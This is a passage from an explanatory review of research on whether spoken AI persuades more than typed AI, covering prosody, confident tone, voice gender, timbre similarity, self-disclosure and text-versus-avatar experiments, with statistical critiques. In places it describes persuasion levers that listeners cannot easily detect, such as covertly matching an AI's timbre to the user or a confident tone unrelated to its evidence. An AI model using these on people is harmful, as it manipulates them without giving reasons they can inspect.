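Someone reading a typed case for the driving charge can imagine any kind of planner making it. When the AI speaks, it has to sound like a particular kind of person, perhaps a brisk young man or a tired older woman. Speech also adds meaning through stress. "The bus would save *you* £222" hints that other people would save less, while "the bus *would* save you £222" hints at a catch.

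| Cue | In speech | Closest equivalent in typed chat |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | More pitch, loudness or length on one word | Italics or word order |
| Emotion | A warm, flat or irritated tone | Choice of words, punctuation, emoji |
| Confidence | Faster speech, lower pitch, falling pitch at the end of a sentence | "Certainly" instead of "I think" |
| Apparent sex and age | Pitch, speaking rate and timbre | A name or a portrait |
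| Similarity to the listener | Timbre and accent | Shared vocabulary |

A typed chatbot can leave out nearly everything in the right-hand column, but a voice always has some pitch and pace, and listeners may hear even a deliberately neutral voice as bored. An experiment that compares text with "voice" therefore compares text with one or a few of the many voices the developer could have chosen.

The three theories offer little guidance on which voice to choose. An eager salesman and a bored one would rank the same under all three, so predictions about tone have to come from research on speech and persuasion.

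### Emphasis fitted to the listener

English speakers usually stress what is new to the listener and put less stress on what she already knows. *Lexical and information structure functions of prosody and their relevance* (Zora, Bowin and colleagues, 2025) explains that prosody in this way highlights the most relevant part of a message. If the resident has just said she drives in three days a week, a considerate speaker would reply, "Three days a week would cost you over *twelve hundred pounds*." If the speaker stressed "three" instead, the sentence would sound like a correction.

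Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, tested whether this kind of emphasis makes an AI more persuasive. They had 212 people interact with a conversational agent that recommended a camera. The agent used text, a standard synthetic voice, or a voice whose prosody matched what the user already knew. They measured persuasion by how positive people felt about the brand.

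The voice with fitted prosody produced a better attitude to the brand than text did, and the researchers reported no other voice that did so. In their analysis, the advantage came from the agent seeming more human-like and its recommendation seeming more personal. They suggest that synthetic speech has to reach a certain quality before people hear it as human-like, and that fitted prosody can raise it to that level.

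If they are right, speaking aloud gives an AI no advantage by itself. That would help explain why the scripted assistant in the pasta experiment gained nothing from its voice. It would also fit poorly with media richness theory, which treats being personal as a property of the medium, because here two voices in the same medium seem to have differed in how personal they were.

However, showing that the fitted voice beat text is not the same as showing that it beat the standard voice. Suppose the average attitudes, on a seven-point scale, were 4.8 for text, 5.0 for the standard voice and 5.3 for the fitted voice. With three equal groups of about 71 people and a standard deviation of 1.1, any difference between two groups has a margin of error of

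1.96 × 1.1 × √(2/71) ≈ 0.36 points.

In this invented example, the fitted voice is significantly ahead of text (by 0.5 points). The standard voice's lead over text (0.2) is not significant, and neither is the difference between the two voices (0.3). These results would fit the headline finding but leave open whether the prosody made any difference.

An experiment of this size can also reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which would be roughly 12 points on the 100-point scale used for the driving charge. When a small experiment finds a significant effect, the estimate tends to be too large. I expect a repeat with several thousand people would find a smaller advantage for the fitted voice, if any.

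The proposed explanation has the weakness of every mediation analysis, since people who like a recommendation may be more likely to call it personal. A fourth group could help by reading the text version with the important words in italics, which would give them the emphasis without a voice. If this group liked the brand as much as the people who heard the fitted voice, the benefit would come from stressing the right words, which a typed AI can also do.

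Newer systems should be able to produce prosody that fits the conversation more easily. In a cascade, the text-to-speech program may receive only the sentence it has to read, so it has to predict which words are new to the user. A model that handles the whole conversation as sound can use what the user said when it produces intonation.

### Sounding confident

People often resist a sales pitch when they recognise the words as one, but they seem to resist persuasion through tone less. *Voice Persuades* (2019) describes four experiments on people who tried to persuade others by changing how they spoke, for example in pitch and volume. These changes influenced listeners' attitudes and choices, even when listeners noticed the attempt. Speakers who modulated their voices seemed more confident and no less sincere.

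Even a listener with persuasion knowledge, who recognizes that an AI is being used to sell her something, can respond to its assured tone. A warning label may therefore be less effective against a confident voice than against a pushy script.

But the speakers in those experiments were people. When a colleague sounds sure of a figure, she has probably checked it, and she will be embarrassed if it is wrong. An AI's tone may not reflect the quality of its evidence, and a text-to-speech program can read a false claim as smoothly as a true one. Listeners might learn to discount a confident synthetic voice, but they might never do so, given how poorly people spotted false claims in the typed experiments.

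Sounding confident doesn't always help human speakers either. *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with listeners who were giving a message a moderate amount of thought. A falling pitch improved persuasion only under certain circumstances. This is consistent with the elaboration likelihood model, in which a confident tone can act as a shortcut for people who are barely listening but can also make people listen more closely, which doesn't help a speaker whose argument is weak.

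### Tone and age in sales voices

Two studies of synthetic sales voices reached different conclusions about age. Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, asked 335 people to imagine shopping with a voice assistant, which read out product reviews of about 30 words. Positive and neutral tones were the most persuasive, as were middle-aged male voices and younger female ones.

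The result for tone is hard to interpret because the researchers used a sad voice only for negative reviews of the product and never used a cheerful voice for them. The fair comparison is between cheerful and neutral readings of the same positive review, but the overall finding groups those two tones together.

Pias and colleagues made voices sound younger or older by changing their pitch and speaking rate, so "middle-aged" in their study also means a particular pitch and pace. They had planned to include voices that sounded like people in their sixties, but dropped them after people in pilot tests had trouble recognising the age. A developer who picks a voice labelled "mature" can't assume that users will hear it that way.

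Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, ran five randomised field experiments in which a sales chatbot made 123,946 calls to real customers. The apparent age of the voice had no overall effect. Gentle and stern tones did better than a coquettish one, and whether the voice was male or female mattered only in combination with its emotional tone.

They found no voice that was best for everyone. The effects varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekday or at the weekend. Some of these differences may be chance, because dividing customers in enough ways will turn up a few groups that respond unusually. The lack of an overall age effect is more dependable, and I would give it more weight than the preference for certain ages in the imagined shopping trips.

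One of their clearest results was that calls that made plain statements were more successful than calls that used questions or rhetorical phrasing. This is a difference in wording rather than sound, so a typed chatbot could use plain statements too.

### Male and female voices on the phone

There were reasons to expect a male voice to have an advantage in politics. In the 2012 US House elections, candidates with lower voices were more likely to beat higher-voiced opponents, except when the opponent was a woman, according to Scientific American's *Deep Voice Gives Politicians Electoral Boost*. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) note in *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* that people also apply gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices.

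With human speakers, it is difficult to tell whether listeners are reacting to the voice or to differences in how men and women phrase an argument. Even trained actors struggle to vary one while keeping the other constant in live conversation. In a 2026 *PNAS* study, Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and his colleagues addressed this problem by using AI callers that had the same instructions whichever voice they used.

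Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*. In May and June 2025, the researchers recruited about 4,300 American adults and asked for their views on government spending on defence and on aid to the poor. For each topic, people answered three questions, such as whether spending should go up or down, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. They then randomly assigned each person a topic to discuss and a male- or female-sounding caller, balancing the groups by gender and party.

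A Russian newspaper report, Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), adds details about the calls. They lasted two to three minutes and used 14 synthetic voices with various accents. The system was a cascade built around GPT-4o, so the model received a transcript and could not detect hesitation in the person's voice. The system asked what the person thought and then gave several arguments for the opposite view. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, although the caller didn't repeat this on the phone.

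On average, people moved towards the AI's side. If the AI spoke for half of a call at 150 words a minute, it said about 150 to 225 words in the whole call, fewer than the 294 in a single average reply from the typed AI that faced the expert debaters.

A persuasive effect, as the term is used here, requires a control group, so the change in someone's opinion from before to after a call doesn't count as one. The control group matters more than usual when the AI always argues against the person's starting position. Someone whose true opinion is 50 might answer 56 on one day and 49 on another. If the AI argues against her because she answered 56, her return towards 50 looks like persuasion even if she ignored every word.

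The comparison between voices doesn't have this problem, because the same drift would affect both groups. Busby and his colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between male and female voices. People changed their views more on defence than on aid, and women tended to change theirs more than men. The study randomly assigned topics but not listeners' gender, so some other difference between men and women could explain the last result.

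*The Sound of Persuasion*, an earlier summary of the study on the website of Busby's laboratory, also found no overall effect of the voice's gender, but it reported "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes and none for male voices. A conference abstract by Preece, in *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI*, uses the same words. In the published version, however, according to Век, the penalty was small, appeared in an exploratory analysis of particular groups and needs further testing.

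The more cautious version is easier to defend. With a standard deviation of 25 points, comparing about 2,150 people per voice gender gives a margin of error of 1.5 points. Dividing them by topic and by the side the AI took leaves about 540 people per voice in each group, which doubles the margin to 3 points. Testing whether the penalty is larger for one position than for another requires comparing two of these differences between voices, which raises the margin to about 4 points. Unless the penalty is large, it would be hard to distinguish from noise in this experiment.

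Using 14 voices was a strength. Suppose the persuasive effects of individual voices vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. An experimenter who uses a single voice could then get an estimate 4 points above or below the average across voices, however many participants she recruits. Averaging over 14 voices reduces that error to about 1 point. Many experiments with voice AI use only one or two voices, and their margins of error usually don't include this variation between voices.

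None of the participants had the same conversation in text, so the experiment can't show whether speaking helped. If the male and female voices had both been 5 points more persuasive than text, or both 5 points less, the difference between them would still have been zero. The experiment also didn't vary confidence, warmth or emphasis. It rules out a large average effect of the voice being male or female, on two topics, in short calls.

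### Voices like the listener's own

Timbre is the quality that makes two voices sound different even at the same pitch and volume. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, used machine learning to measure how similar two voices are in timbre and to test whether people are more easily persuaded by a voice like their own.

In her 2023 dissertation, *A Threat or a Promise?*, Hyun measured timbre with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. These numbers describe how the energy in a short piece of sound is spread across frequencies, on a scale that roughly follows human hearing. A computer can compare them to score how similar two voices are, and the voices that Hyun's measure scored as similar also tended to sound similar to people.

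Hyun's later study in the *Journal of Marketing Research* began with more than 7,000 pitches from *Shark Tank*, a television programme in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. According to the University of Cincinnati's *UC research*, entrepreneurs did better with investors whose voices resembled theirs. Hyun then looked at over 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. She had no recordings of the backers, so she measured how close each speaker's voice was to an average voice, which should sound fairly familiar to most people. Campaigns raised more money when the speaker's voice was closer to average.

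Television pitches and crowdfunding campaigns can't establish that timbre caused the effect. An investor may favour someone from the same region or social background, and the two may sound alike for that reason. Hyun told Nautilus that the effect remained after she controlled for gender and pitch (Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026)), but accent and class remain possible explanations. The four experiments that followed are better evidence. People listened to advertisements and trusted speakers more when the speakers' voices resembled their own.

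In five laboratory studies in the dissertation, people trusted a recommender more when its voice resembled their own, and they were more likely to accept its recommendation. This held for AI-simulated voices as well as human ones. Because users speak to a voice AI, a company could in principle adjust the AI's timbre to match theirs within the first few sentences. Users would probably not notice, and the match would give them no reason that they could inspect and reject.

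How much a company would gain is less clear. On Kickstarter, the advantage of an average voice was weaker for campaigns that the site's staff had endorsed, and Hyun says similarity matters most when people have little other information. Someone who hears a fifteen-second advertisement is in that position. The resident who has spent ten minutes discussing exemptions and bus fares has many other ways to judge the AI, so I expect timbre to matter less to her.

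An AI's voice could also be too similar to the user's. None of the AI voices in Hyun's experiments sounded exactly like the participant, and she thinks an exact match could seem creepy, especially if people learned that a company had done it on purpose. The *Future You* experiment went well beyond the similarity she tested by giving the AI a clone of the user's voice. But that AI openly played an older version of the user, so users had a reason to expect it to sound like them, which they wouldn't have with a sales assistant.

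### Human-like voices and perceived risk

A pleasant voice might also influence people by making them less wary. Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and his colleagues surveyed 277 users of AI voice assistants. People who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and people who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* reports that human-likeness and perceived risk were not directly linked, but were connected mainly through enjoyment.

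The relationship was also curved, with each increase in comfort lowering people's sense of risk by more than the one before. Chen suggests that people use their feelings about the technology as a guide because they can't see how it works, and that those who feel attached to an assistant stop thinking about the risk.

We can't tell from a survey whether the voice started this chain. Someone who is relaxed about technology may for that reason enjoy her assistant, describe it in human terms and worry little about security. The survey also measured perceived risk, not whether people ignored real risks, although the university's headline suggests they did.

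Experiments that assigned people to a voice offer little support for Chen's account. Adding a voice did not detectably change perceived risk in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, and the smart speaker raised the most concern about security in Voorveld and Araujo's scenarios. Neither study used a voice as natural as today's or followed people long enough for them to become attached to it, so Chen's account could still be right about long-term users.

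Scam calls are a harder test because the risk is real and the caller wants people to overlook it. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* summarises a study of 4,100 people and six AI voice models. Up to 36% of participants would or might have fallen for the most successful calls, and people had difficulty telling the AI voices from human callers. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive participants found the caller, largely regardless of whether they thought the caller was human. This predictor is less informative than it seems, because someone who has just decided to do what a caller asks is likely to say that the caller was persuasive.

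## What users do differently when they talk

Users have less chance to rehearse their words when they speak than when they type (lower rehearsability). Speaking may also change how much they say and what they reveal about themselves. Each of these differences could make the AI more or less persuasive.

| When the user talks instead of typing | Could help the AI persuade | Could hinder it | Link to persuasion |
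|---|---|---|---|
| She can't revise what she says | Her first reaction shows what worries her, and she has less time to work out an objection | A blunt "no" comes out before she can soften it | Inferred |
| She says more | The AI has more to adapt to | She may raise more objections | Inferred |
| She discloses different things | She tells more stories from her own life | She admits fewer embarrassing facts, which may be her real reasons | Inferred |
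| She dwells more on feelings than on reasons | This favours enjoyable products | This works against practical ones | Measured for choices between products, but with no AI arguing for either |
| She can interrupt | The AI can answer an objection at once | She can stop an argument halfway | Inferred |

### Longer answers and more ideas

Galasso, Nannicini and Nozza (2024), in *We Need to Talk*, randomly assigned people in Italy to type or record their answers to open questions about AI, public policy and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Nobody replied to the participants, so the experiment isolates the effect of speaking. Spoken answers were about 14 words longer, a large difference given that the average answer had 17. They had simpler vocabulary and more repeated words, but also more personal experience. ChatGPT, which the researchers used as a judge, rated them more informative.

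The researchers attribute the difference to editing, since typists can reread an answer and delete part of it, while speakers see no text that would tempt them to. People who had to record their answers were also more likely to drop out or leave a blank recording, so some of the difference may arise because those who stayed were more talkative.

An AI interviewer seems to have a similar effect. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared 252 interviews in which people spoke, typed or chose between the two. Spoken answers had 236% more words than typed ones and 138% more unique words, but only 28% more themes. If a typed interview yields 10 themes in 100 words, a spoken one would yield about 13 themes in 336 words. The AI therefore learns somewhat more about the speaker, but much less per word. Valli is head of research at Glaut, whose interview platform she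 used, according to the notice for her talk *Static Online Surveys vs AI-Moderated Interviews*.

The debates Jain and Wang analysed are closer to a persuasive conversation, because the AI always took the opposite side. The 203 business students debated questions such as what Netflix should prioritise in its content strategy. They chose whether to speak or type for each debate, and 92% did both during the term, so Jain and Wang could compare those students' spoken debates with their typed ones.

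Students used 263 more words per debate when they spoke. They repeated themselves more but also covered a wider range of ideas. Most of the extra range came with the extra words. Adjusting for length reduced the gap on the researchers' measure from 1.40 to 0.18, which was still statistically significant. In one typed debate, a student made three arguments in the first message and spent the rest of the conversation refining them. A student who defended the same position aloud moved on to new points about using AI to create content, cutting production costs and testing new kinds of entertainment.

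Comparing students with themselves removes the effect of some students being chattier than others, but a student may have chosen to speak on days when she had more to say. Jain and Wang measured the breadth of the arguments, but not their quality or whether anyone changed their mind.

Talking can also save time. Students averaged 375 words per debate overall, which works out at roughly 250 when they typed and 510 when they spoke. Galasso and colleagues cite research that found speaking to be three times as fast as typing for short answers. At 50 typed or 150 spoken words a minute, the students' side of a debate would take

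250 ÷ 50 = 5 minutes to type, or
510 ÷ 150 = 3.4 minutes to say.

The AI would hear twice as many words and still have 1.6 minutes left, enough to speak another 240 words. That could partly make up for the information it loses by speaking slowly.

### Does the AI gain from hearing more?

An AI can adapt its argument only to what it knows about the listener. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* describes debates in which GPT-4 presented universal basic income to Republicans as a way to boost economic growth and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. One of the researchers attributed GPT-4's advantage to this choice of arguments. But a form can collect a single fact like political affiliation, so the result doesn't show that another 260 words from the user would help. In other typed experiments on political persuasion, personalising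 the message mattered less than how developers trained and prompted the model.

The resident's extra words might help more if they contain her actual objection. Suppose she types, "I don't think the charge is fair." If she were speaking, she might add, "I mean, my mum's in hospital on the other side of town, and there's no bus after nine." The AI could then drop its argument about congestion and talk about exemptions for hospital visits. This is plausible, but a proper test would have to vary how much the AI knew about her and keep everything else the same.

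Talking more could also make the resident harder to persuade. The AI was the students' opponent in Jain and Wang's debates, so a wider range of ideas mostly meant more ways of disagreeing with it. If the resident gives five reasons against the charge, the AI has five to answer, and hearing herself give them may make her more certain. An AI could try to counter this by asking what she would like about a quieter street, so that she uses the extra talk to give reasons for the charge.

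### Personal stories and embarrassing facts

People seem to tell more stories but admit less when they talk than when they write. *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones* (Schober, Conrad and colleagues, 2015) randomly assigned 634 iPhone users to interviews by text message or by voice. Either a person or an automated system asked the questions. By text, 46.4% of people said they were or had been smokers, compared with 36.6% by voice, and 25.4% admitted exercising less than once a week, compared with 12.9% by voice. People also disclosed more to the automated system than to a human interviewer, whether they texted or spoke.

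Someone nearby might overhear what a user says. Confessing by text was also easier in this experiment than it would be in a chat with an AI, because people only had to send a single letter or number. Out loud, the resident might therefore talk freely about her mother's hospital visits without mentioning that she can't afford £9 a day. If the AI took the hospital visits for her main reason, it would be arguing about the wrong thing.

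Iglesias and Packard found the same preference for text, but only with an AI. They had 205 students imagine a medical assistant asking for personal information before a check-up and rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to provide it.

| Assistant | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.75 | 4.50 |
| Human | 4.86 | 5.81 |

When the assistant was human, students said they would disclose more by voice than in writing. Iglesias and Packard cite Schober and colleagues as evidence that people disclose more to each other by voice, but that experiment found that they disclose less. It is also the better guide to behaviour, because its participants answered real questions, while the students only stated an intention. The student study also used Google Translate for the AI's voice.

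In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, people who typed also disclosed more than those who spoke. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, used a language model to score how much the 981 participants disclosed. However, the researchers gave the voice versions of ChatGPT instructions that changed what they said as well as how they sounded. The typed version also disclosed about as much "personal" information as its users did, so people may have been matching its style. This makes it hard to attribute the difference to typing.

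Two other studies found smaller or mixed differences. Valli's participants rated their willingness to open up similarly in all three groups, although the ratings didn't measure what they left out. Grau, Zierau and Blohm (2026), in *The Impact Of Voice Interfaces On Strategic Misreporting During Self-Disclosure*, asked 155 people about their health habits. People who spoke gave fewer flattering answers than people who typed, perhaps because they had less time to embellish. The two groups didn't differ significantly on unflattering habits, but a study of that size could easily miss a 10-percentage-point gap like the one Schober and colleagues found for smoking.

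None of these studies tested whether learning more about people made an AI more persuasive. Many people would also rather not speak. In Valli's study, 55% preferred text, mainly for comfort and privacy, and 84% to 90% of text participants in Schober and colleagues' study wanted to use text again. If people avoid a voice AI or end the conversation early, it has less chance to persuade them, even if it could learn a lot from those who stay.

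### How speaking changes what people choose

Speaking can influence a decision even when no AI replies. Schindler, Maiberger and colleagues (2023) argued in *How speaking versus writing to conversational agents shapes consumers’ choice* that people focus more on feelings when they speak and more on reasons when they write. The researchers expected people to lean towards products bought for pleasure when speaking and towards practical ones when writing.

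In one experiment, students read about an action film and a documentary, sent a voice or text message with their thoughts about both, and then picked one to see. Of the 53 who spoke, 66% picked the action film, compared with 37% of the 54 who typed. The difference is 29 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points. Nobody replied to the messages, so an AI's voice can't explain the result.

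The researchers also used software to rate how analytical the messages were on a scale from 1 to 100. Typed messages averaged 57 and spoken ones 31. People nearly always sound less formal when they talk, so this score could reflect style more than thinking, although a second method gave similar results.

In another experiment, 444 people told a shopping agent what mattered to them in a tablet for entertainment and then rated either an Apple or an Acer. Intention to buy the Acer averaged 4.54 among people who spoke and 3.56 among those who typed. For the Apple, the averages were 4.96 for speaking and 5.09 for typing, too close to distinguish. Schindler and colleagues suggest that people already know what they think of a famous brand, so they rely less on whatever comes to mind as they talk.

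These are measured effects on choices or intentions, but the agents asked people for their views without arguing for either product, so the effects are not evidence that an AI persuades better by voice. If the effect carries over to persuasion, its direction would depend on what the AI is promoting. A voice AI might do well selling a weekend away but badly selling travel insurance. In the experiment by Ischen and colleagues, branded pasta ingredients sold equally well in speech and text, but participants followed a script and had little reason to describe their feelings.

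In the driving charge example, an AI used to persuade the resident to take the bus might do better to let her type about reasons, such as the £222 saving, and talk about feelings, such as the relief of not sitting in traffic.

### Arguing back

Whether people bother to argue may matter more than how many words they use. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote the replies in both groups. It had instructions to persuade participants towards the opposite of their initial position.

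People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many thought it couldn't really hold an opinion or its position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

The researchers varied what people believed about their partner, so this is good evidence that the belief made the AI more persuasive. The role of arguing back is less certain, because someone who finds an argument convincing will object less. The mediation analyses of social presence have the same weakness.

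Other studies disagree on whether people's belief that they are talking to an AI affects persuasion. According to PsyPost, people in the GPT-4 debates who thought their opponent was an AI also changed their opinions more. But they were guessing, and an unusually polished argument could have both persuaded them and revealed that it came from an AI. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which the change in people's beliefs did not depend on whether they saw the AI as a machine or a person. The results may differ because conspiracy theories depend on facts that someone can check, whereas facts can't settle a preference for exercising in the evening.

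If Tomaino is right, a more human-sounding voice could make an AI less persuasive, although social presence theory is usually taken to imply the opposite. Suppose the resident doesn't argue with a chatbot because she thinks it can't change its mind. If it says "hmm, that's a good point" in a warm voice, she might feel that it can, and she may start to defend her position.

The spoken experiments described so far can't settle this, because none of them randomly varied whether people believed they were talking to an AI. Everyone in Busby and his colleagues' phone calls knew they were talking to one, while people in the scam calls judged for themselves whether the caller was an AI.

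The pace of speech could also suppress objections. In Schober and colleagues' interviews, turns typically started 4 seconds apart by voice and 16 seconds apart by text. People who texted more slowly gave more precise numbers, which suggests they used some of the time to think. That fits Robert and Dennis's argument that people are less able to examine a message in live conversation.

On the other hand, a listener can say "no, hang on" mid-sentence, if the system allows it, but voice systems can also interrupt the user. In the ChatGPT trial, an automated classifier flagged 14% of messages from the more expressive voice for ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3% of typed messages. Fang and colleagues suggest that the voice may have cut people off before they had worked out what they wanted to say. An AI that interrupts may miss the objection it most needs to answer, and the resident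 may end the call unpersuaded without having said why.

An experimenter could test how much arguing back protects people from persuasion by asking half the participants to voice every objection they think of and the rest simply to have a conversation. If arguing back does protect people, the first group should change their minds less. Running the experiment in both speech and text would show whether the protection is weaker in speech, where people have only a few seconds to think of an objection.

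## Experiments that compare text, voice and avatars directly

Most of the experiments described so far examined one feature of speech at a time. Someone choosing between a chatbot and a voice AI needs to know which changes people's minds more overall when both use the same language model. Few researchers have tested this. In October 2026, Frantzi and colleagues, whose spoken AI argued about feminism, called the evidence comparing voice with text "sparse".

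Four studies come closest to testing whether spoken AI persuades more than written AI, but each has a serious limitation. One was too small, one added a face along with the voice, one never tested speech against text, and one didn't measure persuasion. None used GPT-Live.

### How many people a comparison needs

Researchers often express the difference between two groups as Cohen's d, which is the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. In the driving-charge example, voice had a 2-point advantage and ratings had a standard deviation of 25, so d was 2 ÷ 25 = 0.08.

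With n people in each group, an estimate of d has a standard error of about √(2/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach the usual threshold, and another 0.84 leave enough room for bad luck. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² ≈ 16 ÷ d².

Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of people needed. The table shows what this means for three of the four studies and for an experiment large enough to detect a d of 0.1.

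| Study | People per group | Smallest d it could reliably detect | Equivalent in points, if the standard deviation is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Future You* | 23 | 0.83 | 21 |
| Climate experiment | 95 | 0.41 | 10 |
| Four-week ChatGPT trial | About 327 | 0.22 | 5.5 |
| An experiment built to detect d = 0.1 | 1,600 | 0.10 | 2.5 |

Without adjusting for people's earlier ratings, the pasta experiment could detect differences as small as about d = 0.33, and the experiment on fitted prosody could detect differences as small as about d = 0.47. Adjusting for those ratings would lower both figures by about 40% if earlier and later ratings correlate at 0.8.

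The difference between text and voice is probably near the bottom of the table. In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that typed conversations were more persuasive than a single written message from the same AI, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. With a standard deviation of 25, that is a d of 0.12 to 0.14, which would take roughly 800 to 1,150 people per group to detect. Replacing a single message with a conversation seems a bigger change than adding a voice to the conversation, so the effect of voice could well be smaller.

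If the true d is 0.1, an experiment with 23 people per group has about a 6% chance of finding a significant difference. That chance would be 5% if the two modalities had identical effects, so a null result from such a study is almost no help in distinguishing a d of 0.1 from no difference.

Showing that two modalities persuade equally well takes slightly more people than finding a difference. Researchers must choose a margin in advance and show that the true difference falls inside it. For a margin of 0.1 standard deviations either way, they would need about 1,700 people per group, even if the modalities were equally persuasive.

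### Three versions of an older self

The experiment by Albrecht and colleagues had the best set of groups for this comparison. Participants described their lives and goals and uploaded a photograph, which an image model aged by thirty years. Claude 4 then invented memories for the older self and played that role for about seven minutes.

The text and voice groups both saw a still portrait, so comparing them shows the effect of switching from text to speech. Comparing the voice and avatar groups shows the effect of making the face move. A control group talked to an AI with a generic voice and a neutral still face.

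The main outcome was future self-continuity, or how connected people feel to the person they will become. The table shows how much higher each group scored than the control group, after adjusting for starting scores.

| Outcome | Text | Voice | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future self-continuity | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| How vividly people imagined their future self | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.08 |

All these gains were statistically significant, but the differences between text, voice and avatar were not. The researchers concluded that the benefit came from the personal content of the conversation, not its format, and they recommended text where resources are limited.

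The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the data support. Future self-continuity was 0.16 points higher with voice than with text. The standard errors of the comparisons with the control group were 0.20 to 0.24. If the standard error of the difference between voice and text was similar, the margin of error was at least 0.4 points. In that case, the benefit of voice could have been nearly double that of text or 40% smaller.

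The data are also too imprecise to test media naturalness theory's claim that a voice should matter more than a face. Switching from text to voice raised future self-continuity by 0.16, while making the face move lowered it by 0.02, which fits the theory. For vividness, the pattern was reversed, with a rise of 0.02 from voice and 0.20 from the moving face, but either pattern could be due to chance.

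The advice about text is easier to defend, because personalised text did better than a generic AI that spoke. A voice evidently can't make up for impersonal content, at least for this purpose.

Feeling closer to your future self also differs from being persuaded, and the AI didn't argue for a position that participants could accept or reject. The study's "persuasion" measure was participants' own rating of the AI's influence. These ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups, though people who gave higher ratings also gained more future self-continuity (a correlation of 0.39). As with ratings of social presence, high ratings may be a result of that gain rather than its cause.

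People's ratings of how persuasive an AI is can miss differences in how much it changes their opinions. Frantzi and colleagues found that people rated a spoken AI as about equally persuasive whichever side it argued, although it moved opinions more than twice as far when it argued one side than when it argued the other.

In the older-self experiment, the topics people discussed also differed between modalities, which could matter for persuasion. Careers and business made up 53% of the messages in text. Messages about the meaning of life and hopes for the future made up 19% in text, 26% with voice and 31% with the avatar. People who type to an AI may therefore have a different conversation from people who talk to it, even when the AI has the same instructions. If the resident typed about bus fares but spoke about her mother in hospital, the AI would have to answer different objections in each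 modality.

### A talking avatar and greener packaging

The climate experiment by Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn is the best evidence that a spoken AI can outperform a typed one. The 576 American participants chose between two products in each of four categories: snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit. Both products in each pair cost the same, but one had less packaging. Participants chose once before and once after a conversation of at least five minutes with a text chatbot or one of four talking avatars. A control group had no conversation.

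The avatars were a beluga whale, Greta Thunberg, Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. The unnamed woman (the generic avatar) is the fairest comparison with the text chatbot, which was also generic.

| Outcome | Generic avatar minus text chatbot | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Products with less packaging (0–4) | 0.398 | 0.103 to 0.674 |
| Environmental attitudes (1–7) | 0.106 | −0.076 to 0.287 |

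The difference in product choice amounts to about 10 more sustainable choices per 100. With 95 people per group, the interval implies an effect size (d) of roughly 0.4, which is about the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect, so the estimate may be too large. If the true advantage were 0.2 products, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference about 28% of the time, and the significant estimates would average about 0.38 products.

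Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, though. The other three avatars beat text by 0.50 to 0.60 products. These comparisons all used the same text group, so an unusually low score in that group would have inflated them all. But all four avatars also beat the control group, by 0.40 to 0.61 products, which a low text score can't explain. The avatars probably did raise sustainable choices in this task, even if the generic avatar's true advantage is smaller than 0.398.

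The typed conversation had no detectable effect. Text users chose more sustainable products than before, but so did people who had no conversation, and the adjusted difference between the two groups was 0.002. This is surprising because typed AI moved opinions by 10 points or more in other experiments.

The AI's instructions may be the reason. It had to keep its turns short, could compare refill packs with other packaging only once, and could give other figures only if the participant asked. The text chatbot therefore couldn't use the large amount of evidence that seems to make typed AI persuasive. A chatbot with the facts-and-evidence instruction from the *Levers* study might have matched or beaten the avatar.

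The advantage of 0.106 on the seven-point attitude scale converts to 1.8 points out of 100, with an interval from −1.3 to 4.8. The interval includes both zero and the 2-point advantage in the driving-charge example. None of the conversations made people significantly more willing to donate part of a study bonus to a climate cause or to share climate information. The share they would donate differed from the control group's by between −2.3 and 1.4 percentage points.

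Participants neither paid for nor received a product. They repeated the same kind of choice shortly after discussing packaging, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped for. Talking to an avatar with a face might have made them more eager to give the answer they thought was wanted. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn acknowledge this possibility, and the null results for donations and attitudes fit it. Those results would also fit a real effect limited to concrete choices, as in the petition experiments, where changing opinions and getting people to act were largely separate.

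People gave the generic avatar and the text chatbot the same average score, 4.69 out of 7, for attractiveness, trustworthiness and expertise combined, so the avatar didn't do better by seeming more credible. This is evidence against the idea that social presence might persuade by raising credibility, although the researchers didn't measure presence. They also cite a virtual reality experiment in which giving an agent a body increased presence but didn't reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks.

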